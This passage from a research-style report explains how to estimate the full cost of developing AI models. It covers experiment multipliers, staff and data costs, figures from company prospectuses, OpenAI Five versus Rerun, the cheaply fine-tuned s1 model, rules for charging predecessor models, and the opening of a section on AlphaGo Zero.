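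Part of the error came from assuming ordinary GPUs in an average data center, when Google had used its own more efficient chips and data centers. But even for an organization with average equipment, the estimate would have been almost 19 times too high, mainly because it assumed the search had tested its candidates on a full-size model, when it had used a small one. In the formula, Strubell and her coauthors had too large a value for the average size of an extra run.

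Patterson and colleagues also complained that some readers had mistaken the cost of the search for the cost of training a single model. Such a search happens once, and people who later use the design don't have to repeat it. Its cost is part of the cost of discovering the design, but it would be a mistake to add all of it to the cost of every model built with that design.

So estimates of the total cost can be too high as well as too low. Someone who suspects that a published price omits a lot of research can easily overcorrect by assuming hundreds of full-size runs that never took place.

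### Choosing settings on small models

Developers have a strong incentive to tune on small models, but the settings don't always carry over to larger ones. In a conventional setup, the best learning rate changes as a model gets wider (as each layer gets more units). A learning rate that works well for a small model can make a large one learn badly or fail altogether.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to avoid searching for hyperparameters on the large model. They scale each layer's starting parameter values and learning rate according to its width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by a similar amount at any width. The best settings then stay nearly the same as the model grows, so a developer can search for them on a small version and use them directly on the large one.

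In one test, researchers tuned the hyperparameters of a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as pretraining. If that had been the only development work, the total cost would have been 1.07 times the cost of the final run. In another test, they transferred hyperparameters from a model with 13 million parameters to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, and the tuning cost about as much as pretraining BERT-large once. The saving was smaller mainly because BERT-large is a much smaller model, which left less room to shrink the experiments.

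Transfer of this kind reduces only one part of the cost. It works for settings such as the learning rate, but not for those that control overfitting (when a model learns its training examples too closely), because their best values depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. The method also doesn't choose the data mixture or design the rewards for reinforcement learning, so a company that has solved the tuning problem may still have a multiplier of 5. For Olmo 3, development work on mid-training and data mixing alone took 2.4 million GPU-hours, more than all its final runs.

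### Choosing a multiplier without a log

For most models, outsiders have no access to a log, so analysts have to take a multiplier from another source. In their 2024 study of frontier training costs, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total computing was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, a range with a geometric midpoint of about 2.2.

| Project | Multiplier | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models | 1.5 | Electricity |
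| OPT-175B | About 2 | Carbon emissions |
| BLOOM | 2.7 | Electricity |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 | GPU-hours |
| Helium (Moshi's text model) | 6.5 | GPU-hours |
| Moshi as a whole | More than 25 | GPU-hours |

The first three projects fall well within the range, and the last three are above it. The range fairly describes large language models from the period when pretraining was nearly all of the work. Since then, developers have added stages and put much more effort into testing data. The newer studies also had better records, and Moshi's go back to the first day of the project. Model size may explain some of the difference too. The most expensive final runs that Cottier and colleagues priced, such as GPT-4's, cost tens of millions of dollars, and no one repeats such a run many times. But the company-wide shares that Denain and Wu estimated suggest that large developers also spend heavily on research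 computing, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These measurements are enough for a rough procedure:

1. Decide whose cost is in question. For a rerun by someone with the finished recipe, the multiplier is 1. The measured multipliers describe developers doing their own search, so they suit discovery cost. A follower's multiplier should usually be lower.

2. Start from the most similar project. For a language model with an established design and little post-training, 1.5 to 3.5 is reasonable. For one with extensive data experiments and several stages of post-training, 4 to 8 fits Olmo 3 and leaves some room on either side. For a new kind of system, the only modern example is Moshi, and a range as wide as 10 to 40 is hard to avoid.

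3. Look for a floor. The analyst can price the experiments the developer describes in its paper and add them to the final run. The result is often far too low. For Moshi, the ablations and safety analyses in the paper would have given a multiplier of only about 4.

4. Look for a ceiling. A developer can't use more GPU-hours than it had. Kyutai's main cluster had 1,016 GPUs, which could supply about 6.7 million GPU-hours in nine months. The project actually used about half of that. The ceiling is especially useful when the final run is very small, because a multiplier then says little and it is better to estimate the development compute directly.

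5. Keep the units consistent. A multiplier measured in GPU-hours should be applied to a price based on GPU-hours. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the same project has a lower multiplier in FLOP. (Morrison and colleagues write that measuring in FLOP would widen the gap between development and final runs, but lower utilization in development would narrow it.)

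6. Check for double counting. Synthetic data and earlier models may already have their own lines in the total.

Suppose an outsider estimates that the final run of a new reasoning model cost $4 million, and that the true cost could be higher or lower by a factor of 1.9, as in the estimate for GPT-4.5. The model resembles Olmo 3, so the outsider uses a multiplier between 4 and 8, with a geometric midpoint of 5.7. The central estimate for all computing is then about $23 million. If both ranges have an 80% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 80% range for the total is about $11 million to $47 million. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the cost of the final run. However, the multiplier may be more uncertain than this calculation assumes, because the range of 4 to 8 is based on only Olmo 3 and one component of Moshi, and both come from labs that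 are unusual in publishing their records.

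## Adding staff and checking the total against company accounts

The $23 million in the last example pays for computing but not for the people who designed and ran the experiments. An outsider can estimate their cost from the list of contributors in a model's technical paper:

*staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × yearly pay × years of development*

Cottier and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. A listed contributor may have worked full-time for two years or given a week of advice. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a contributor's share of full-time work was probably between 5% and 80%, with a median of 20%. They took pay figures from two websites that publish salary data. Base salaries were about $150,000 a year, and taxes and benefits added 25–40% to that. Equity, which is pay in company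 shares, added between $35,000 and $490,000. The median for the whole package was $330,000.

GPT-4's paper lists 284 contributors. At the median values, they equal 57 full-time people, costing about $19 million for each year of development. If the average contributor worked 5% of full time, the cost would be under $5 million a year, and at 80% it would be $75 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the average share of full time worked, which developers rarely publish. It also depends on when development began, because Cottier and colleagues count staff time from the first experiments to publication. Their published shares imply at least $40 million for GPT-4's staff, or a little over two years at $19 million a year.

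| Share of total development cost | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware (amortized) | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the hardware and energy rows include experiments as well as the final run. The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49%. Cottier and colleagues consider that unusual, partly because Google's own chips cost it less than bought ones. The Gemini paper also lists 941 contributors, and the staff estimate may be too high even with 428 of them counted at about 1% of full time each.

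Total development cost should include equity paid to staff, because the researchers would probably not have worked for salary alone, and existing shareholders bear the cost as their stakes shrink. An estimate of how much money a new developer must raise could leave much of it out, since a company can pay people in shares without spending cash.

### Data that developers got for free

Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring training data, and most other estimates do too. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, object that this ignores the largest cost. They calculated what it would cost to pay people to write each model's training text from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about $2.1 billion per trillion words. Across 64 language models, they estimated that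 writing the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They give a ratio of 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, although the second figure is well outside their own range.

Both the speed and the wage are deliberately low. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing.

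The calculation is relevant to what developers might owe writers, but it doesn't measure what a developer must spend to reach a capability. People wrote most of this text for other reasons, and many developers train on the same text. Charging the full cost of writing it to each model would be like charging the full cost of a cluster to every model trained on that cluster. An analyst could assign each model a share of the cost, but there is no accepted rule for doing so. It is more practical to price free text at zero, state that assumption, and add whatever the developer paid for text.

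Those payments can be large. Some developers have licensing agreements with publishers and social media companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 when it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Its operating loss for 2025 included $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a copyright suit brought by authors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That is almost four times the central estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. The whole sum was recorded in one year, so an analyst assigning it to particular models would have to decide how many to spread it over.

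### From the company's budget to its models

An analyst can also start with a company's total spending on research computing and estimate how much of it went into final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending in the prospectuses for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which made this possible for both companies. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs, mostly from FLOP totals, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

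| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Final runs, share of spending | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, amount | About $480 million | About $32 million | About $27 million |
| Spending divided by final runs | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

Olmo 3 falls within this range, since development took 82.2% of its GPU-hours and the final runs took the other 17.8%.

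Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's training some months before releasing it. For MiniMax, that meant models released in calendar 2025. If spending triples in a year, it grows by about 30% a quarter, so a lag that is wrong by one quarter changes the result by roughly that much. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb, and the gap was probably longer for GPT-4.5.

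Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the uncertainty in the share. For each company, they drew a utilization and a price per GPU-hour at random from likely ranges, along with a FLOP total for any model whose developer disclosed too little, and then calculated the share. They repeated this 50,000 times and used the spread of the results as the range of uncertainty. Within each round, they used the same utilization and price for all of the company's models because they think these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Drawing them separately would let high guesses for some models cancel low guesses for others, making the final range too narrow.

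MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its final run at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. If the estimates for the other models stay fixed, the ends of that range would change MiniMax's share from 22.6% to about 13% or 46%. They defend the central figure by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's 2025 revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which they acknowledge is too low because the spending total still includes research on video. If video also took about a third of research spending, the share for everything else would be around 18%.

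MiniMax's spending total may also be unreliable. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives $142 million for research computing in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than the $141 million given for the twelve months that include those nine, so either the two figures use different definitions or the $141 million omits the last quarter of 2024. If that quarter is missing and cost as much as an average quarter of 2025, the true share is about 17%.

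The same breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025. Since the twelve-month figure is $216 million, this would mean Z.ai spent only $33 million in the half-year before. Growth that fast is possible, but it would make the result very sensitive to the choice of lag. Z.ai's total also covers only fees to outside computing providers, not the equipment it owns, so its true share is probably somewhat below 12.3%.

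Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a higher share on final training runs, since these companies can learn from the leaders and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and MiniMax's higher share depends largely on an uncertain estimate for one video model.

### What the shares imply for a single model

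OpenAI's figure has the least reliable source. Epoch AI took it from press accounts of documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research cost to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it. If the $1 billion was the full cost, the total would be $4 billion and final runs would account for 12%.

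None of these corrections changes the finding that final runs accounted for less than half of OpenAI's spending. To reach half, the runs would have had to cost $2.5 billion, and their estimated cost is $480 million. Most of that estimate is for GPT-4.5, whose run would have cost $1.19 billion even with all its inputs at their high values.

Estimating the cost of a particular model from a company's share is much harder. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion by its $480 million of final runs gives 10.4, but this is not a development multiplier for the models it released, because part of the $5 billion paid for research on models it had not yet released. A growing company always spends some of this year's budget on next year's larger models.

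Suppose a company spends $4 on research for every $1 it spends on final training runs, so its true multiplier is 5. It does the research a year before the runs. Its final runs cost $100 million this year and will cost $300 million next year. This year's accounts include $100 million for final runs and $1.2 billion for research on next year's models. Final runs make up 7.7% of the total, and the apparent multiplier is 13.

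OpenAI's research budget probably grew more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that the company split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users. That suggests around $8 billion for research computing in 2025, or 1.7 times the 2024 figure. If final runs grew at the same rate and research came a year before the runs it supported, the multiplier would fall from 10.4 to about 6.6. With a six-month gap, it would be a little over 8. Outsiders don't know the real gap, and research for different models overlaps, so these figures show only roughly how large the correction should be.

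If OpenAI explored an approach for GPT-4.5 and then dropped it, that work belongs in GPT-4.5's discovery cost, but work on a future model doesn't. Some research, such as better training software, helps several generations of models, and it makes sense to spread its cost over them. Company accounts don't separate these kinds of work, so an analyst has to state how much of the budget to charge to the model.

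The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments do less computation per dollar because their utilization is lower. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilization and everything else 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the FLOP. The apparent multiplier would then fall from 10.4 to 5.7, before any correction for work on future models. This adjustment is appropriate when estimating how much computation a discovery took, but not how much money it took.

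### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's prospectus can be used to check estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI's breakdown put the company's 2025 spending on computing at $6.8 billion and its total expenses at $9.7 billion. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion and $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The computing estimate was 7% too low and the total was 23% too low, with the *Bartz* settlement accounting for about half of the gap in the total. The small error in the computing estimate makes the press-based figure for OpenAI's computing somewhat more credible, though the Anthropic reports came from December and needed much less projection.

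The prospectus doesn't separate final runs from other research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free users accounted for at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same calculation gives $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Dividing this spending among current releases would overstate their cost far more than in OpenAI's case, because the spending grew almost fivefold in a year.

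Anthropic calls its computing "a single, shared resource" and does not disclose how it divides the cost among training, research and serving. According to the filing quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single run may take weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars", and is not guaranteed to succeed. Without a specific cost for the final runs, nobody can calculate a share comparable to the three in the table.

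Changes in the price of computing can also distort comparisons between periods. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic paid for $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. A company that runs its experiments on such capacity will appear to have done more research than one that planned ahead, even if both performed the same number of operations. OpenAI has no public prospectus yet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) reports that the company has pushed its listing to 2027.

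For staff costs, the Chinese prospectuses are more useful, because Epoch AI could separate pay from other expenses.

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing for customers | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |

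For every dollar of research computing, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Staff therefore made up 25% and 28% of their combined spending on staff and research computing, below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found. Most of the difference may arise because Cottier and colleagues used amortized computing costs, while MiniMax and Z.ai mostly rent, and rental estimates are about twice as high. Doubling the computing cost in the earlier study lowers its staff shares to 17–32%, a range that includes both companies. The companies' staff figures also appear to cover all employees, including those in sales and administration, so the share for researchers alone would be lower.

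Pay at a leading American developer can be much higher. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, it had a profit margin of 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The two results differ by about $3.1 billion. A program that matches employees' donations accounts for $2.0 billion of that, leaving roughly $1.1 billion for stock-based pay if there were no other large adjustments. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, so stock-based pay would be about $200,000 per employee for the quarter. The top of the range that Cottier and colleagues used for equity was $490,000 for a full year.

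An analyst should therefore choose a staff ratio from a company similar to the model's developer. If the outsider's reasoning model came from a developer like MiniMax or Z.ai, staff would add $8 million to $9 million to the $23 million for computing. The total would be about $32 million, before any charge for data or earlier systems.

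## Charging for earlier systems and borrowed models

The $32 million estimate for the outsider's reasoning model still leaves out the cost of whatever the developer took from earlier systems. Developers inherit earlier work in several ways, and each can leave a cost uncounted.

The most direct way to build on earlier work is to start from another model's weights (its trained parameters). DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its V3 model further. A developer can also start from random parameters but reuse the settings and code of an earlier project. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, began with random parameters, but the company had already built several versions of AlphaGo. In distillation, a stronger model writes some of the training data. Developers also use published findings, which cost almost nothing to read but may have cost someone else millions of dollars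 to produce.

These hidden costs matter more than they used to. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so an estimate that covered only pretraining left out little of the training cost. With distillation, much of the work behind a new model may have been done in another company's data center.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

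Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It had learned by playing against current and older versions of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports how much computing that training took, and how much a second run took once the training method was finished.

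OpenAI Five trained over ten months, while the team was still working out how to build it. The team enlarged the neural network, gave it more information about the game, and let it take new actions. The game's publisher also released new versions, and the system had to play the latest one. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so the team transferred the trained parameters into the altered network, preserving as much skill as possible, and continued training. The team called this method surgery. When it added units to a layer, for example, it set their outgoing connections to zero, so the larger network at first behaved exactly like the old one. One surgery enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, not counting many failed attempts.

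After the championship, the team trained a second system, called Rerun, from random parameters. Rerun used the final versions of the game, network and settings throughout training.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Changed throughout training | Final version from the start |
| Training period | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to July 12, 2019 |
| Compute, in petaFLOP/s-days | 820 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
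| Compute, in FLOP | 7.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Games won against the other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI Five had used 770 petaFLOP/s-days when it beat the champions, and the paper's statement that Rerun took about 20% of the resources seems to refer to that figure. But Rerun played against the final version of OpenAI Five, so that version's total of 820 petaFLOP/s-days is the better comparison. The final version used 5.5 times as much compute as Rerun and played much worse. (One passage of the paper has Rerun ending on June 12, but July 12 fits the two months reported elsewhere in the paper.)

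OpenAI Five and Rerun provide unusually direct evidence on discovery cost and rerun cost. Experiment logs and company budgets include work for other purposes, but one team trained both of these systems for the same game, measured their compute in the same way and had them play each other. Rerun used none of OpenAI Five's parameters, but Berner and colleagues write that training like Rerun's would have been impossible at the outset, because the team developed the final code and game environment using lessons from training OpenAI Five.

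A final run can also cost far more than a rerun. OpenAI Five kept its parameters through every surgery, so the whole ten months count as its final run, including much of the search for a recipe. An outsider who used the cost of that run to estimate the cost of copying the system would have overestimated it by a factor of more than five.

The ratio of 5.5 is only a rough measure of the extra compute that search required, though. The team stopped Rerun while it was still improving and already far better than OpenAI Five. Matching OpenAI Five would have taken less than 150 petaFLOP/s-days, so the ratio at equal skill is higher. On the other hand, some of OpenAI Five's compute went into adapting to new versions of Dota 2, which a developer working on an unchanging problem wouldn't need to do. Surgery itself may also have impaired the model, since the repeatedly altered model leveled off at a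 lower skill than the fresh one reached.

Even so, surgery probably saved a lot of compute. Berner and colleagues calculate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months. At Rerun's rate, those restarts would have used 3,000 petaFLOP/s-days, almost four times what OpenAI Five used. Berner and colleagues call their comparison naive because the team would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. But inheriting weights can clearly reduce the compute needed to develop a capability for the first time, as well as to reproduce it.

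The published totals for both runs cover only the GPUs that updated the parameters, which accounted for about 30% of the money spent on the training run. Another 30% went to GPUs that chose actions in the practice games, 30% to ordinary processors that ran the games, and 10% to overhead. The full computing cost was therefore about 3.3 times the cost of the GPUs included in the published totals. If the proportions were similar in both runs, the ratio between the two runs' costs stays about the same when all computing costs are included.

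Other omissions affect only OpenAI Five's total, which excludes small studies, ablations, false starts and any training before the last time the team started from scratch. It also excludes an earlier project on one-on-one Dota, in which a partly different group built the first Dota agent and the interface to the game. The 820 petaFLOP/s-days are therefore a minimum for the computing that the discovery took, while Rerun's 150 are close to all the computing of the same kind that a rerun takes. Neither total includes staff time.

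### s1, the reasoning model for under $50

Unlike Rerun, which inherited a recipe but no parameters, s1 inherited almost everything. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to build a model that reasons at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does. Their model, s1-32B, took 26 minutes to train on 16 H100s, which is about 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘Reasoning’ Model for Under $50* (Bailey, 2025) reports that Niklas Muennighoff told TechCrunch he could rent the computing for about $20. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) gave the same upper limit and described it as a tiny fraction of o1-preview's cost.

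The team collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them from one set of math problems. For each question, Gemini wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The team then discarded badly formatted questions and those that a Qwen model could already solve, and chose 1,000 from the rest, favoring variety and long reasoning. It fine-tuned a Qwen model on those 1,000 examples. Other companies had paid to develop all the models the team used.

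| Model | Developer | What s1 took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba | All the starting parameters, and help in removing easy questions |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental | Google | The reasoning and answers used as training data |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Grading of answers and sorting of questions by subject |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | Help in removing easy questions |

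The base model's pretraining cost is easy to estimate because its size and the amount of training data are public. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.8 million H100-hours at 35% utilization. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs about $5.5 million, roughly 400,000 times as much as training s1. This figure omits Alibaba's own post-training and experiments. The teacher's cost is harder to estimate because Google hasn't published what Gemini cost to train.

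The price also leaves out the team's own experiments. To check whether 1,000 examples were enough, the team trained another version on all 59,000, which took 394 GPU-hours, or about $790. That run alone used 56 times as much compute as the final run. The two versions scored about the same, so anyone repeating s1 can skip the larger run, but the team couldn't have known that beforehand.

Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, the Qwen model solved 8, the fine-tuned model 15, and Gemini, the teacher, 18. The fine-tuned model's score rose to 17 with budget forcing, in which software adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, making it continue. This takes no extra training but uses more computing for every answer. SiliconANGLE's headline holds for competition math, but on a test of PhD-level science questions s1 scored 59.6% and o1-preview 73.3%.

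Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the base model could already reason and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and says the 1,000 examples reveal the ability. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the AIME and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%. The students had the same teacher, so most of the difference must come from the base model. This suggests that a very cheap fine-tuning run depends on an expensive base model, though it doesn't prove that the base model could already reason.

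The teacher seems easier to replace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, used R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's. So s1 needed a strong teacher but not necessarily Gemini, and charging it with everything Google spent on Gemini would be hard to justify. The $14 is a correct price for the last step, but as Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* pointed out, that doesn't mean anyone can train such a model from scratch for $50.

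### Three ways to charge for a predecessor

An analyst can charge a new system with the full cost of its predecessors, charge it nothing because the money is already spent, or split the cost among all the systems that use them.

An invented family of four models shows how the rules differ. A developer spends $12 million on Base, a pretrained model. It spends $3 million turning Base into Chat, then $4 million training Chat further to make Reasoner. It spends another $1 million training a small model, Mini, on Reasoner's outputs. The total is $20 million.

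| | Full charge | No charge | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $12 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Chat | $15 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Reasoner | $19 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Mini | $20 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| Sum | $66 million | $20 million | $20 million |

The last column divides the cost of each step equally among the system it produced and the later systems that depend on it. Base's $12 million becomes four shares of $3 million, Chat's $3 million becomes three shares of $1 million, and Reasoner's $4 million becomes two shares of $2 million.

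Full charging is suited to estimating what a newcomer would have to spend to build Mini with no access to any earlier model. That estimate is $20 million, or somewhat less if part of the work on Chat was irrelevant to Mini. Adding up the fully charged figures for all the models overstates the total, because the sum counts Base's cost four times, Chat's three times and Reasoner's twice. The family then seems to have cost $66 million, more than three times what the developer spent. An estimate of the whole industry's spending would be too high for the same reason if it charged every model built on Qwen with the full cost of Qwen.

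Epoch AI's database uses full charging for base models. *Estimation* explains that a model's training compute includes the compute used to train any pretrained model it was built on, with fine-tuning recorded separately. Under this rule, s1's training compute would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost all of it from Alibaba's training of Qwen. The rule is useful for comparing models, but adding up training compute across the database would count Qwen's pretraining again for each model built on it.

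Charging nothing is right for a developer that already has Reasoner and is deciding whether to build Mini, because it has already spent the first $19 million. The two models' figures also add up to the correct total. But Mini then looks like a $1 million model, and a reader might conclude that anyone with $1 million could build one. Developers can also make a new model look cheap by recording as much of the work as possible under an older one. European regulators use a similar rule for some companies that modify another developer's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, such a company's duties on documentation, training data and copyright cover only the compute and data it added. Companies that modify the most powerful models must meet the full set of safety obligations.

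Splitting is the best rule for comparing the costs of several products, because each product bears part of the shared cost and the products' costs sum to the total. Lab A did this earlier when it charged its project a quarter of the cost of a $12 million model. But each share depends on how many systems use the predecessor. If the developer later builds a fifth system directly on Base, each share of Base falls from $3 million to $2.4 million, and the reported cost of all four existing models falls. A developer could fix the number of shares in advance, but it would have to guess how many models it will build.

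Nobody knows how many systems use a popular open model. If 1,000 systems used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1's share of the $5.5 million pretraining cost would be $5,500, about 400 times the $14 spent on its own training. If 100,000 systems used it, the share would be $55. An analyst estimating s1's cost would do better to report the $14 and the $5.5 million separately and say who paid each.

### How much of the search a follower can skip

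A second developer's costs depend on how much of the earlier spending it can avoid. Denain and Wu argue that if most of a leader's budget goes on exploration, a rival that learns what worked could reach the same result for a fraction of the cost. Rerun used 82% less compute than OpenAI Five, which gives an idea of the saving when a developer has the complete recipe. A rival with only a published paper, like Lab B, would normally save less.

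Distillation can bring a follower's cost below the rerun cost because the follower doesn't have to repeat the teacher's training. It needs a base model, the teacher's outputs and enough compute to train on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, discusses distillation done covertly or against a model's terms of use in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It says the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the follower can get and how much training compute it has.

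Distillation can require little data. Epoch AI puts the amount needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and Epoch estimates that these could have contained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much.

Followers have also caught up quickly without the original developer's code. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. This tenfold difference is weak evidence of what DeepSeek saved by following, because Epoch's figure for o1 assumes that nearly all the compute went into its base model, GPT-4o. DeepSeek's base model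 took less compute, but that didn't depend on knowing that o1 worked.

Still, Epoch doubts that followers can save enough by copying to make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. It points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't removed the need to experiment. A follower that learns of a new method also has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

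The last two points are about which developer leads, and they don't show that reaching a given ability is expensive for a follower. If a leader and a follower both learn a technique that halves the cost of training, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower can reach the previous frontier for half the money.

The followers' spending on experiments is more relevant, but it doesn't show how much search they skipped. A leader might spend $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run, and a follower might match its model with $9 million of experiments and a $3 million run. Experiments would then make up 75% of the follower's budget, even though it avoided 90% of the leader's spending on search. Some of a follower's experiments may also be attempts to develop something new. To measure the saving, an analyst would need two equally capable models and the full search cost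 of each, and neither MiniMax nor Z.ai has published enough for that.

Epoch has more specific evidence on distillation, though it calls that evidence patchy. On a single test, a distilled model can match one trained with several times, or even hundreds of times, more compute. Across a broad range of tests, Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the effect of distillation, which was only one part of the method.

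Distillation has other limits. Small student models lose much of the teacher's ability, and a student may do well on the tests its developer had in mind but worse elsewhere. A leading developer can also restrict access to its best model, leaving followers with a weaker teacher. Followers that want a model to reason well across many kinds of tasks will probably still have to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning, including experiments and failed runs.

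An analyst can make a rough estimate by adding up the cost of the work a particular follower would still have to do after using the models and methods available to it. A follower with a free base model, access to a strong teacher and one narrow goal may need to spend very little, as s1 did. One that wants to match a leader in all capabilities should expect to pay for much of its own exploratory research, even if it spends several times less than the leader did.

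## AlphaGo Zero: estimates of the compute bill and what they omit

AlphaGo Zero is a good case for testing these methods because outsiders have estimated the price of its training, other developers have built similar programs, and DeepMind has published some of the work behind the earlier versions. The program plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround the most territory. It became famous for reaching superhuman strength in three days, starting from only the rules, and people later cited the three-day figure in arguments about how suddenly AI might improve.

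### What the *Nature* paper reports

The main source is *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, published in *Nature* in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in these games, the program ran 1,600 simulations, each following a line of play and using the network to judge the final position. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network then made the next searches stronger.

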